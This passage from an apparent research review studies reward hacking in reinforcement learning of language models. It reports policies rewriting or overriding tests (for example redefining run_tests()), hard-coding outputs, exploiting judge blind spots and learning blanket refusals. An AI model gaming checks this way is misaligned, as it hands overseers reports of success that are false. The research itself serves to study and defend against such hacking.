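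Wang and colleagues tested how reliably Qwen3-4B could produce each feature by asking for it directly, in 300 trials per feature. According to the judge that awarded the bonus, the model succeeded 100% of the time with words, 98.7% with tone, 95% with self-praise and 66% with format. They conclude that the format spread slowly because it was harder for the model to produce.

With a bonus of 0.5, the favored words went from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, a sixfold increase in their odds. The format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, a 1.7-fold increase. The format's log-odds rose about 26 times more slowly per step.

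A success rate of 66% doesn't seem low enough to explain this. It reduces the expected bonus per attempt from 0.5 to 0.33, which in the rough model slows growth by about a third if quality is unaffected. The policy could also produce the format on request more than twice as often as the 30% it reached after 311 steps. However, the format may be easier to produce in response to those requests than in the training tasks, because many of the tasks have constraints that a three-part structure could violate. Adding the request to the training prompts and measuring both format and quality would be more informative.

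The bonus might not have driven the three-part format's growth at all. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed the time the format took to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, which stayed at 140 to 143 steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes training less sensitive to the size of a bonus, but the same bonuses clearly affected when the favored words spread. The format may have spread mainly because structured answers did well on the tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on these tasks without a bonus, and the format's prevalence in that run would show how much it would have grown anyway.

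## How earlier training, prompts and longer runs change what is reachable

A propensity is specific to one policy, one set of prompts and one point in training. Fine-tuning, an added sentence in the prompt or a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning can each make a policy constantly exploit a flaw in the judge that it never exploited before, even if the judge stays the same.

### Cheating examples in the fine-tuning data

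Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code around an arithmetic puzzle. The policy receives a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and must use each once to reach a target, such as 57. The puzzle comes as two short Python files, one for the solution and one containing the test, and the policy must return both. It earns the reward if the test passes, so it can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the puzzle to one it can solve. A separate check, which doesn't affect the reward, records whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

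They trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on this task with GRPO, and only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating.

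This time Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in more than 96% of their answers. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again, cheating stayed near zero and the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. So that model's cheating came from the cheating examples rather than from fine-tuning in general.

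Just after fine-tuning, all the models still cheated at a rate close to zero. But a model that merely copied the 1.2% rate of its examples would have produced about three cheating answers in every step of 256 responses, which is plenty for reinforcement to begin. Khalifa and colleagues don't report these starting rates precisely enough to show why cheating didn't become common in Llama-3.1-8B. The model may never have learned to cheat from the examples, or it may have cheated occasionally without reinforcement making it cheat more often.

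A second experiment kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that cheated. The table gives the approximate rate of cheating that each model reached in reinforcement learning:

| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% or 20% cheating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, the sharp rise in cheating came later when 5% of the examples were cheating than when the share was larger. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share matters, not the size of the set. But with the size fixed, a larger share also means more cheating examples, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number. Comparing it with the first experiment gives some evidence for the share. With about 187 cheating examples in the first experiment, Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%,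 but 100 were enough to bring it to 80% in this one. However, the first set also had about 15,000 honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the puzzle and left it less to gain from cheating.

Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on data that was 95% honest seems to have made cheating less likely, even though the other 5% demonstrated cheating.

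The examples also seem to have influenced how the policies cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's examples, rewrote the test in nearly all of its cheating answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target every time. In one answer it tried three combinations for the target of 57, ended up with 175, and set the target to 175. Changing the target is a small step from an honest failure, because the policy already has an expression and needs to change only one number to match it. Rewriting the test is a separate idea, which o4-mini's examples supplied. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison suggests that the examples made the difference but doesn't establish it.

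### How far a test file resembles a judge

The test file in Countdown-Code acts as a judge, since its result is the reward and it accepts some wrong answers. A working rewrite of the test always passes, whichever model wrote it, so the differences between models must come from the models themselves. This makes the environment useful for studying reachability.

The analogy has limits. The policy can read the test's code but usually can't see inside its judge. A policy that edits the test also changes its grader, while one that writes "{" exploits an existing flaw. The prompt asks for edited versions of both files, so tampering with the test fits the requested format and is probably easier to find by chance than a lone "{". Khalifa and colleagues make no claim about reward models that grade natural language.

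However, their results on other tasks are relevant to any grader, because training in one environment made a different exploit more common in another. Among answers that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a monitoring model flagged cheating in 3% of those from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% of those produced after all the training on Countdown-Code. The monitor's labels mostly agreed with human annotators'. On HumanEval, the policies tended to hard-code the expected outputs instead of rewriting the test.

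### Asking for exploits

EleutherAI wanted models to learn exploits, so it trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on coding problems with flawed checkers. It tried different mixes of exploits, hyperparameters and numbers of attempts per problem, but the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the flawed checker had missed.

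EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploits, then tested them on 13 others. When prompted for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. Testing with the request would have made the two models look about equally risky. The rates without it matter more for reinforcement learning with an ordinary prompt, because they determine how many exploits the policy samples.

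A prompt can almost entirely determine whether a model cheats. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models with a prompt passage explaining how to override the test. The models cheated almost every time with the passage and almost never without it.

Instructions not to cheat can lose their effect during training. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) added a stern warning against reward hacking to the prompt partway through a run, after the policy had learned to cheat. The hacking rate dropped, then soon rose again. The reward still favored cheating, so any exploits the policy continued to sample could make cheating common again.

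### A hack that started in fewer than one response in 1,000

Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the family EleutherAI had trouble with, learned to cheat without being asked when the environment was simpler. It wrote solutions to medium and hard LeetCode problems, and the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate them. If the model's code defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one. Before training, the model attempted this in 0.09% of responses. In every run without countermeasures, cheating answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. The trained policies cheated on about 79% of new problems.

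At 256 responses per step, the starting rate gives about 0.23 attempts per step, or about 18 in total by step 80. The per-step rate is far below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. An auditor who applied that threshold here would have wrongly ruled out the hack.

Several things probably helped the policy find it:

- The same trick worked on every problem, whereas a trick learned on one of EleutherAI's problems often earned nothing on another.
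- Correct answers were scarce, at about 20% of attempts on the training problems before training. The policy also sampled 16 responses per problem. If only one of the 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.75, compared with 2.5 in a group of eight.
- The learning rate was more than 20 times that of the Countdown-Code runs.
- The prompt gave the name of the function. The wording mattered too, since a fuller description of what the function did was followed by only about 21% cheating, though in a single run.

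The policy could also approach the hack gradually. A correct solution that defined run_tests() still earned full reward, so defining it could become more common before the policy relied on it to cheat. In some runs, a perfect detector removed every cheating response from the updates, but the policy still defined run_tests() more often, and cheating rose to 0.9%. Penalizing cheating responses instead of removing them kept cheating at about zero. An auditor who counts only successful exploits would miss the harmless behavior that leads to them.

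### Documents that describe exploits

A policy can also learn about an exploit from documents in its training data. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts that described three ways to cheat a coding test, such as ending the program before the tests run. The models then mentioned these tricks in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%. On coding problems with no hints, they cheated very rarely, but the original models never had.

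Reinforcement learning amplified this tiny rate in the two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which learned to cheat in both of their runs, but not in GPT-OSS-20b or GPT-OSS-120b. When the prompt described the tricks, all four models learned to use them, even though the prompt also told them not to.

To get the Olmo models to cheat from documents alone, Golechha and colleagues had to sample larger groups of responses and let each update raise a token's probability further. A larger group is more likely to include a rare behavior, and larger probability increases let its frequency grow faster once it appears.

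They also varied the weight of the KL penalty from 0 to 0.1 in runs with Olmo 32B where the prompt described the tricks. Cheating developed faster at lower weights. The formula for the best policy suggests that the penalty mainly affected speed here. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and at a weight of 0.1 a bonus of 4 multiplies a feature's odds by e⁴⁰, enough to make even a one-in-a-million trick nearly universal. (This ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the effective size of the bonus.)

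GPT-OSS-120b can learn to reward hack through reinforcement learning alone. Yudelson and Ivanov got it to cheat with no documents and no KL penalty. They used a more varied set of coding environments and encouraged exploration with a curriculum that changed the mix as the policy mastered some of them. They had designed one environment so that no single trick would defeat all its tests, but GPT-OSS-120b found one by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also learned to cheat, but never found an exploit in the SWE-Fixer environment. Yudelson and Ivanov had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, so its failure there may not reflect a lasting property of the model.

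### Whether long runs go beyond what the model already samples

If reinforcement learning only amplified responses that the starting policy already gives, a large enough sample of responses before training would reveal every exploit that a run could find. Researchers disagree about whether training can also produce correct answers that the starting policy never gives. Much of their evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

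Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of one set of problems before training than after. On two competition problems they examined closely, the original model gave high probability to the trained model's responses. They concluded that training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but did not add new ones.

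Two smaller tests support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 grade-school problems that a model, always choosing the most likely next token, solved only after training. When it sampled tokens randomly instead, the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts before training and 19 after.

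Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide gains. During an ordinary run, some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

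This second result is surprising because standard GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. Chen and colleagues give each failed response a negative reward without subtracting the group's mean, so the update lowers the probability of every response the policy sampled. The policy can then move toward a response it has never sampled, but probably not toward just any response, since *Beyond the Sampled Token* found that the freed probability goes mostly to alternatives that were already likely.

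Failing 256 times also doesn't show that the policy can't reach a solution, because its success rate could still be up to about 1.2%, by the same calculation that gives an upper limit on propensity. This matters more for exploits than for correct answers, because one trick may work on thousands of problems. A trick with a propensity of one in 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts at one problem, but it should appear about eight times in a run of 76,800 responses. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about correct answers, a policy could learn an exploit that 256 attempts at one problem would almost certainly miss.

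Whether longer training lets a model solve new problems may also depend on the subject. Wu and colleagues found that 39 of the 48 questions solved only by the long-trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 were outside mathematics. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They argue that reinforcement learning leaves a model's internal representations largely as pretraining shaped them, so it mostly improves what the model already does well. Training on hard problems can help the model solve ones it couldn't before, but prolonged training on them makes it forget easier ones. This forgetting can outweigh the gains in a familiar subject such as mathematics, while in an unfamiliar subject the model has less to forget.

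Earlier fine-tuning may matter as well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports both outcomes, depending on the earlier training. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, without first fine-tuning on worked solutions, raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

A small amount of teaching can expand what a model can produce more dependably than sampling. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round curriculum. In each round they found the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts and chose 20 problems near it. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to these problems, then continued with GRPO. Across five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it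 by 0.5. Nobody has tried this procedure with exploits of a judge, but Countdown-Code suggests it would work, since a few cheating examples had much the same effect there.

Long runs can also relax the KL constraint without changing the penalty's weight. ProRL periodically resets the reference policy, so the penalty measures divergence from a recent policy instead of the original one. Suppose a run with weight β reaches its optimum, and the developer then resets the reference and trains to the optimum again. Before normalization, the second stage multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) again, so the final policy is the same as the optimum of a single stage with weight β/2. With m stages, the effective weight is β/m.

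Feature A from the earlier example, with its bonus of 1 and propensity of one in a million, appears in 2.2% of responses after one stage at β = 0.1. After a reset and a second stage, it appears in 99.8%. A bias that requires too much KL divergence to exploit in a short run may therefore become reachable in a long one, provided the policy samples the feature at all.

### When an audit expires

A list of the judge biases that a policy doesn't exploit is out of date once the policy changes. The judge's false-positive rates stay useful as long as the judge, its instructions and the kind of problem stay the same. But the policy's propensity to produce each favored feature needs to be measured again after any fine-tuning, after training in another environment, and after a change to the system prompt. It also needs to be checked at intervals during reinforcement learning, because a pattern that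 was rare at the start can become dominant later.

Most of this takes little work. An auditor can keep the table of false-positive rates, sample a few thousand responses from the new policy and recalculate the exposures. Interpreting a small count is harder. A sample of 4,000 responses from Qwen3-4B would have had about a 97% chance of containing at least one attempt to replace run_tests(), but the expected number was only three or four, and an auditor could easily have dismissed them as oddities.

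Searching the fine-tuning data for exploits gives earlier warning, but only if the search doesn't rely on the flawed grader. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini's cheating solutions got through the filter because they passed the test. Finding such examples is also not enough to predict what the policy will do, as the Llama-3.1-8B results show.

Position bias is an exception because no earlier training gives a policy control over the order in which the judge sees the responses. The finding that a policy can't exploit this bias therefore holds until the developer changes how the judge compares responses.

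## What reachability does not explain: judge quality and errors that follow a pattern

An up-to-date audit of exposures can rule out biases toward responses that the policy almost never writes. It is less useful when the policy often writes responses that the judge gets wrong. In two studies of this situation from late 2026, the outcome depended mainly on the judge's errors.

The studies help to separate two claims. The first is that reachability is necessary for exploitation, meaning that a policy can't exploit a bias toward something it can't learn to produce. The second is that reachability fully explains exploitation, including which of the reachable biases a policy exploits and how far.

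Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a version of the first claim. Suppose the judge is accurate except on a set of responses that have a total probability of p under the starting policy. Compare a policy trained on this judge with one trained on the true reward. Up to training time T, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses differ by at most ε, provided that

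p ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the judge's largest error, and B is the length of the longest vector the model uses to represent a response. The proof assumes exact gradients, computed over every possible response. Rare errors would therefore have little effect even if every update included them, because the update weights each response by its probability. The guarantee weakens as training continues, because the largest p it allows shrinks exponentially. It also covers only a simplified model with a single prompt, and it doesn't apply to errors on common responses.

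### Wrong solutions that the policy writes from the start

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The judge was given the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that the solution was correct. Training used GRPO with 64 responses per step and no KL penalty.

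The exploits were fluent solutions with a wrong plan, a misread number or an arithmetic mistake. One solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. The policies already wrote solutions like this before training. On a problem about city populations, where the correct answer was 12,000, the smaller policy's two samples before training gave 7,000 and 14,500, and a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 14,500. At step 22 of training, the policy answered 1,550, and the judge gave that solution an even higher score.

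Wang trained the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges, so the starting policy's propensities can't explain the differences between them:

| Judge | AUROC at start | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Depth | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 0.975 | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 0.989 | 2% |
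| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 0.834 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 0.853 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 0.673 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 0.816 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 0.374 | 33% |

AUROC measures how well the judge's scores separate correct solutions from wrong ones. Depth is the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, divided by the largest rise possible. The policy's accuracy before training was 33%.

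The clearest contrast is between the Qwen judges with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At the start of training, about 50 of the 64 responses in each step were wrong. The smaller judge accepted about 22 of these and the larger one about 8, so neither run lacked wrong answers that earned reward. By the end, the smaller judge accepted almost all of its policy's wrong answers, and that policy had lost most of its accuracy. The larger judge still rejected about half of its policy's wrong answers, and that policy's accuracy held steady.

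Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, AUROC and depth had a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairings share judges and policies. The data also can't separate the judge's accuracy from the gap in ability between judge and policy, the rival explanation Wang set out to test. The judge's size helps within a model family but not across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters range in depth from 0.37 to 0.85.

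As a control, Wang repeated the training with the true answer as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6. None of the judges had produced a detectable gain for that policy, so its lack of progress came from the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which can't be distinguished from zero, so its failure to improve under the judges may have come from the training recipe. But its accuracy didn't collapse under the true reward, which suggests that the weak judges caused the fall to 9% and below.

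A blind test of early warning signs was inconclusive. Wang screened eight candidate measures on eight pairings, chose one based on how the chance of a correct answer varied with the judge's score, and fixed its predictions before training against three new judges. The chosen measure got one of the three pairwise comparisons wrong. Plain AUROC ranked all three judges correctly by depth, but a random guess would do so one time in six.

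In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) had already found similar exploitation when models trained against their own verdicts, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors.

Reachability may still have played a part in Wang's results. Nobody identified the features that distinguish the wrong solutions a judge accepts from those it rejects, so nobody measured their propensity. Those features may be harder to learn when the judge is better. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached a depth of 0.3 against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge at a KL divergence of 5.0 to 7.3 nats. The larger policy needed 13.5 to 15.8 nats to reach the same depth against the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the policy differs in this comparison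 as well as the judge.

These runs had no KL penalty, so the training objective did not penalize that extra divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty prevented excessive hacking in similar runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

### Twelve verdicts that decided a category

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied a case where the favored response was a single phrase that the prompt supplied. The policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The paper reports 814 GRPO runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nearly all with a KL penalty of weight 0.2. Each run trained on 750 questions and tested the policy on others.

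At their default threshold, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies rarely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, they raised it until a judge accepted only 35% of the starting policy's answers. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the judges, then rejected any answer it rated less than about 98% likely to be correct. It rejected the answer "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic because it had rated that answer 96% likely to be correct.

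Judges scored correct answers about former states lower than correct answers about present-day ones. Llama correctly named 12 capitals of former states in the training set, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, but only 1% of present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", Llama correctly named about 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

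To test whether those few verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts and edited only the 12. They used a more lenient threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as an answer key would. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Across three runs of each kind, the lowest refusal rate with rejections was 79%, and the highest without them was 13%. The policies abstained on only 8% and 6% of ordinary test questions, so the overall abstention rate would not have revealed this difference.

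Strictness alone can also cause refusals. When the researchers rejected correct answers at random until Llama abstained about as often as it did under the strict judges, it refused half of the questions about former-state capitals. At the lenient threshold, random rejections led it to refuse only 4–5% of them, so the lenient test gives clearer evidence that patterned errors have an effect of their own.

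"I don't know" was reachable in both senses. The policy could sample it on any question where it was unsure, and the KL penalty was weak compared with the reward. If the judge rejects every answer in a group and some responses abstain, GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases the half-point advantage of abstaining to at least 1.9. With that advantage and a KL weight of 0.2, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of abstaining by more than 10,000.

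Counting abstentions on the affected questions before training would not have revealed the risk. Llama initially named the capital of the Roman Empire correctly in all 32 samples. In training, it learned to abstain on other questions, and it then abstained on this one too, although it had never seen it in training. If training makes a response common on some questions, the policy can also start giving it on others where it was rare before.

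### Which errors carry over to new questions

The policies also learned wrong answers that a judge accepted, but mostly for individual questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

For a cleaner test, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a policy could detect. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

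Propensity and reward did matter within a single question. Wrong answers that the starting policy had given in 2 to 7 of 32 samples became the policy's final answer in 21–26% of cases when the grader rewarded them, and in 0.5% when it didn't. Each run drew about 41 responses to each training question, which is enough to reinforce an answer of that frequency. But the error couldn't spread to other questions, because a wrong date for one event is no use on a question about another.

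Yue and Vance put several kinds of grading error on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| Grading error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary formula | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that one judge favors | 0.09 |
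| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The errors in the last two rows depend on a visible feature of the answer or the question. When the grader rewarded wrong answers of at least five words, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy can lengthen its answer to any question, so each reward reinforces the same behavior.

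A form that a judge prefers isn't always harmful. Llama learned from one judge to answer a set of search-engine questions in full sentences, and it then correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

Yue and Vance found that how much a judge's errors carried over depended on whether the policy could recognize a pattern in them. They had initially expected wrongful rejections to carry over more than wrongful acceptances, because rejections are easier to predict from the question, but a direct test didn't support this (the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.27). The policy also learned patterns faster. It learned rewarded wrong answers mainly when questions repeated, but a judge's pattern of rejections had about the same effect when the policy saw each question only once.

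A policy can also learn to repeat a single string if the judge accepts it for many questions. In one run without a KL penalty, a smaller policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. The lone "{" in the mathematics runs worked the same way.

These results come from short factual questions, and the most detailed results concern capitals. Questions asking which country a place is in showed a similar loss. Llama refused to give 83% of the answers it had been sure of, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections. The effect couldn't be tested on open-ended requests because the judges' mistaken rejections there didn't cluster by category.

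### A filter, and what decides after it

The evidence suggests that a bias must be reachable for a policy to exploit it, but that reachability alone does not determine which bias the policy exploits. Among reachable biases, the outcome depends on how large and reliable the judge's error is and what pattern it follows. The size of the error still matters after exploitation begins, since patterns with higher false-positive rates later displaced the first exploits in several of Lyu and colleagues' runs. A feature's link with quality can also help or hinder its spread.

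Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested flaws that the policy could easily trigger. They trained policies to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it before mostly correct working, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The word "python" was rewarded just as reliably but brought a harmful way of answering with it. The policy wrote imitation code with an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

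The same review describes another flaw in these experiments, one that accepted the trigger only half the time. The policy didn't exploit this flaw, which is what the advantage formula predicts once the policy solves most problems honestly.

A judge at the other extreme makes errors that follow no pattern. If it accepts wrong answers at random with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability r, a correct answer still earns 1 − a − r more on average than a wrong one. With both rates at 20%, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning but gives the policy no pattern to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Any wrong answer in such a run may earn a reward, so a lack of rewarded errors can't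 explain why the policy learned so well.

Zhang's faulty programs are a less artificial example. In 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was wrong, so only faulty code received positive reinforcement. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong output. But the share of false passes hadn't grown after 800 steps, twice the length of the original runs, probably because the errors differed from task to task.

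A defender of the reachability account can reply that these results don't count against it. Wang's judges all graded a policy that wrote fluent wrong solutions from the start, and Yue and Vance's policies could all say "I don't know". When an exploit is equally easy to reach in every run, reachability can't explain the differences between runs, even if it matters elsewhere.

The reply is right, but the same reasoning limits the evidence on the other side. Lyu and colleagues varied how often a policy wrote each pattern, but every pattern they planted was a string that could work on hundreds of problems. Their runs therefore couldn't show what happens when a judge's error is easy to reach but specific to one question. Exposure, their best predictor of the first exploit, also includes the judge's false-positive rate, so it doesn't measure reachability alone.

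The defender could instead widen "reachable" to include how easily a policy can learn a general rule from the judge's errors. The lost capitals would then count as reachable, unlike the arbitrary wrong answers. But anything a policy ends up doing was reachable in some sense, so testing this wider account requires measuring reachability before training.

Yue and Vance suggest taking the answers that the starting policy gives consistently and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. With Llama and the strictest threshold, this count had a rank correlation of 0.65 with later refusals across ten kinds of question. At the lenient threshold, where refusals were few, the correlation was only 0.14.

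A fairer test would vary both reachability and the pattern of the judge's errors in the same experiment. Researchers could plant a response at several rates, then have the judge wrongly accept it either on every question of one kind or on the same number of questions chosen at random. If reachability matters most, the planted rate should determine how far the response spreads to new questions. If the pattern matters more, a response planted at a low rate but rewarded on one kind of question should spread further than one planted at a high rate but rewarded on random questions.
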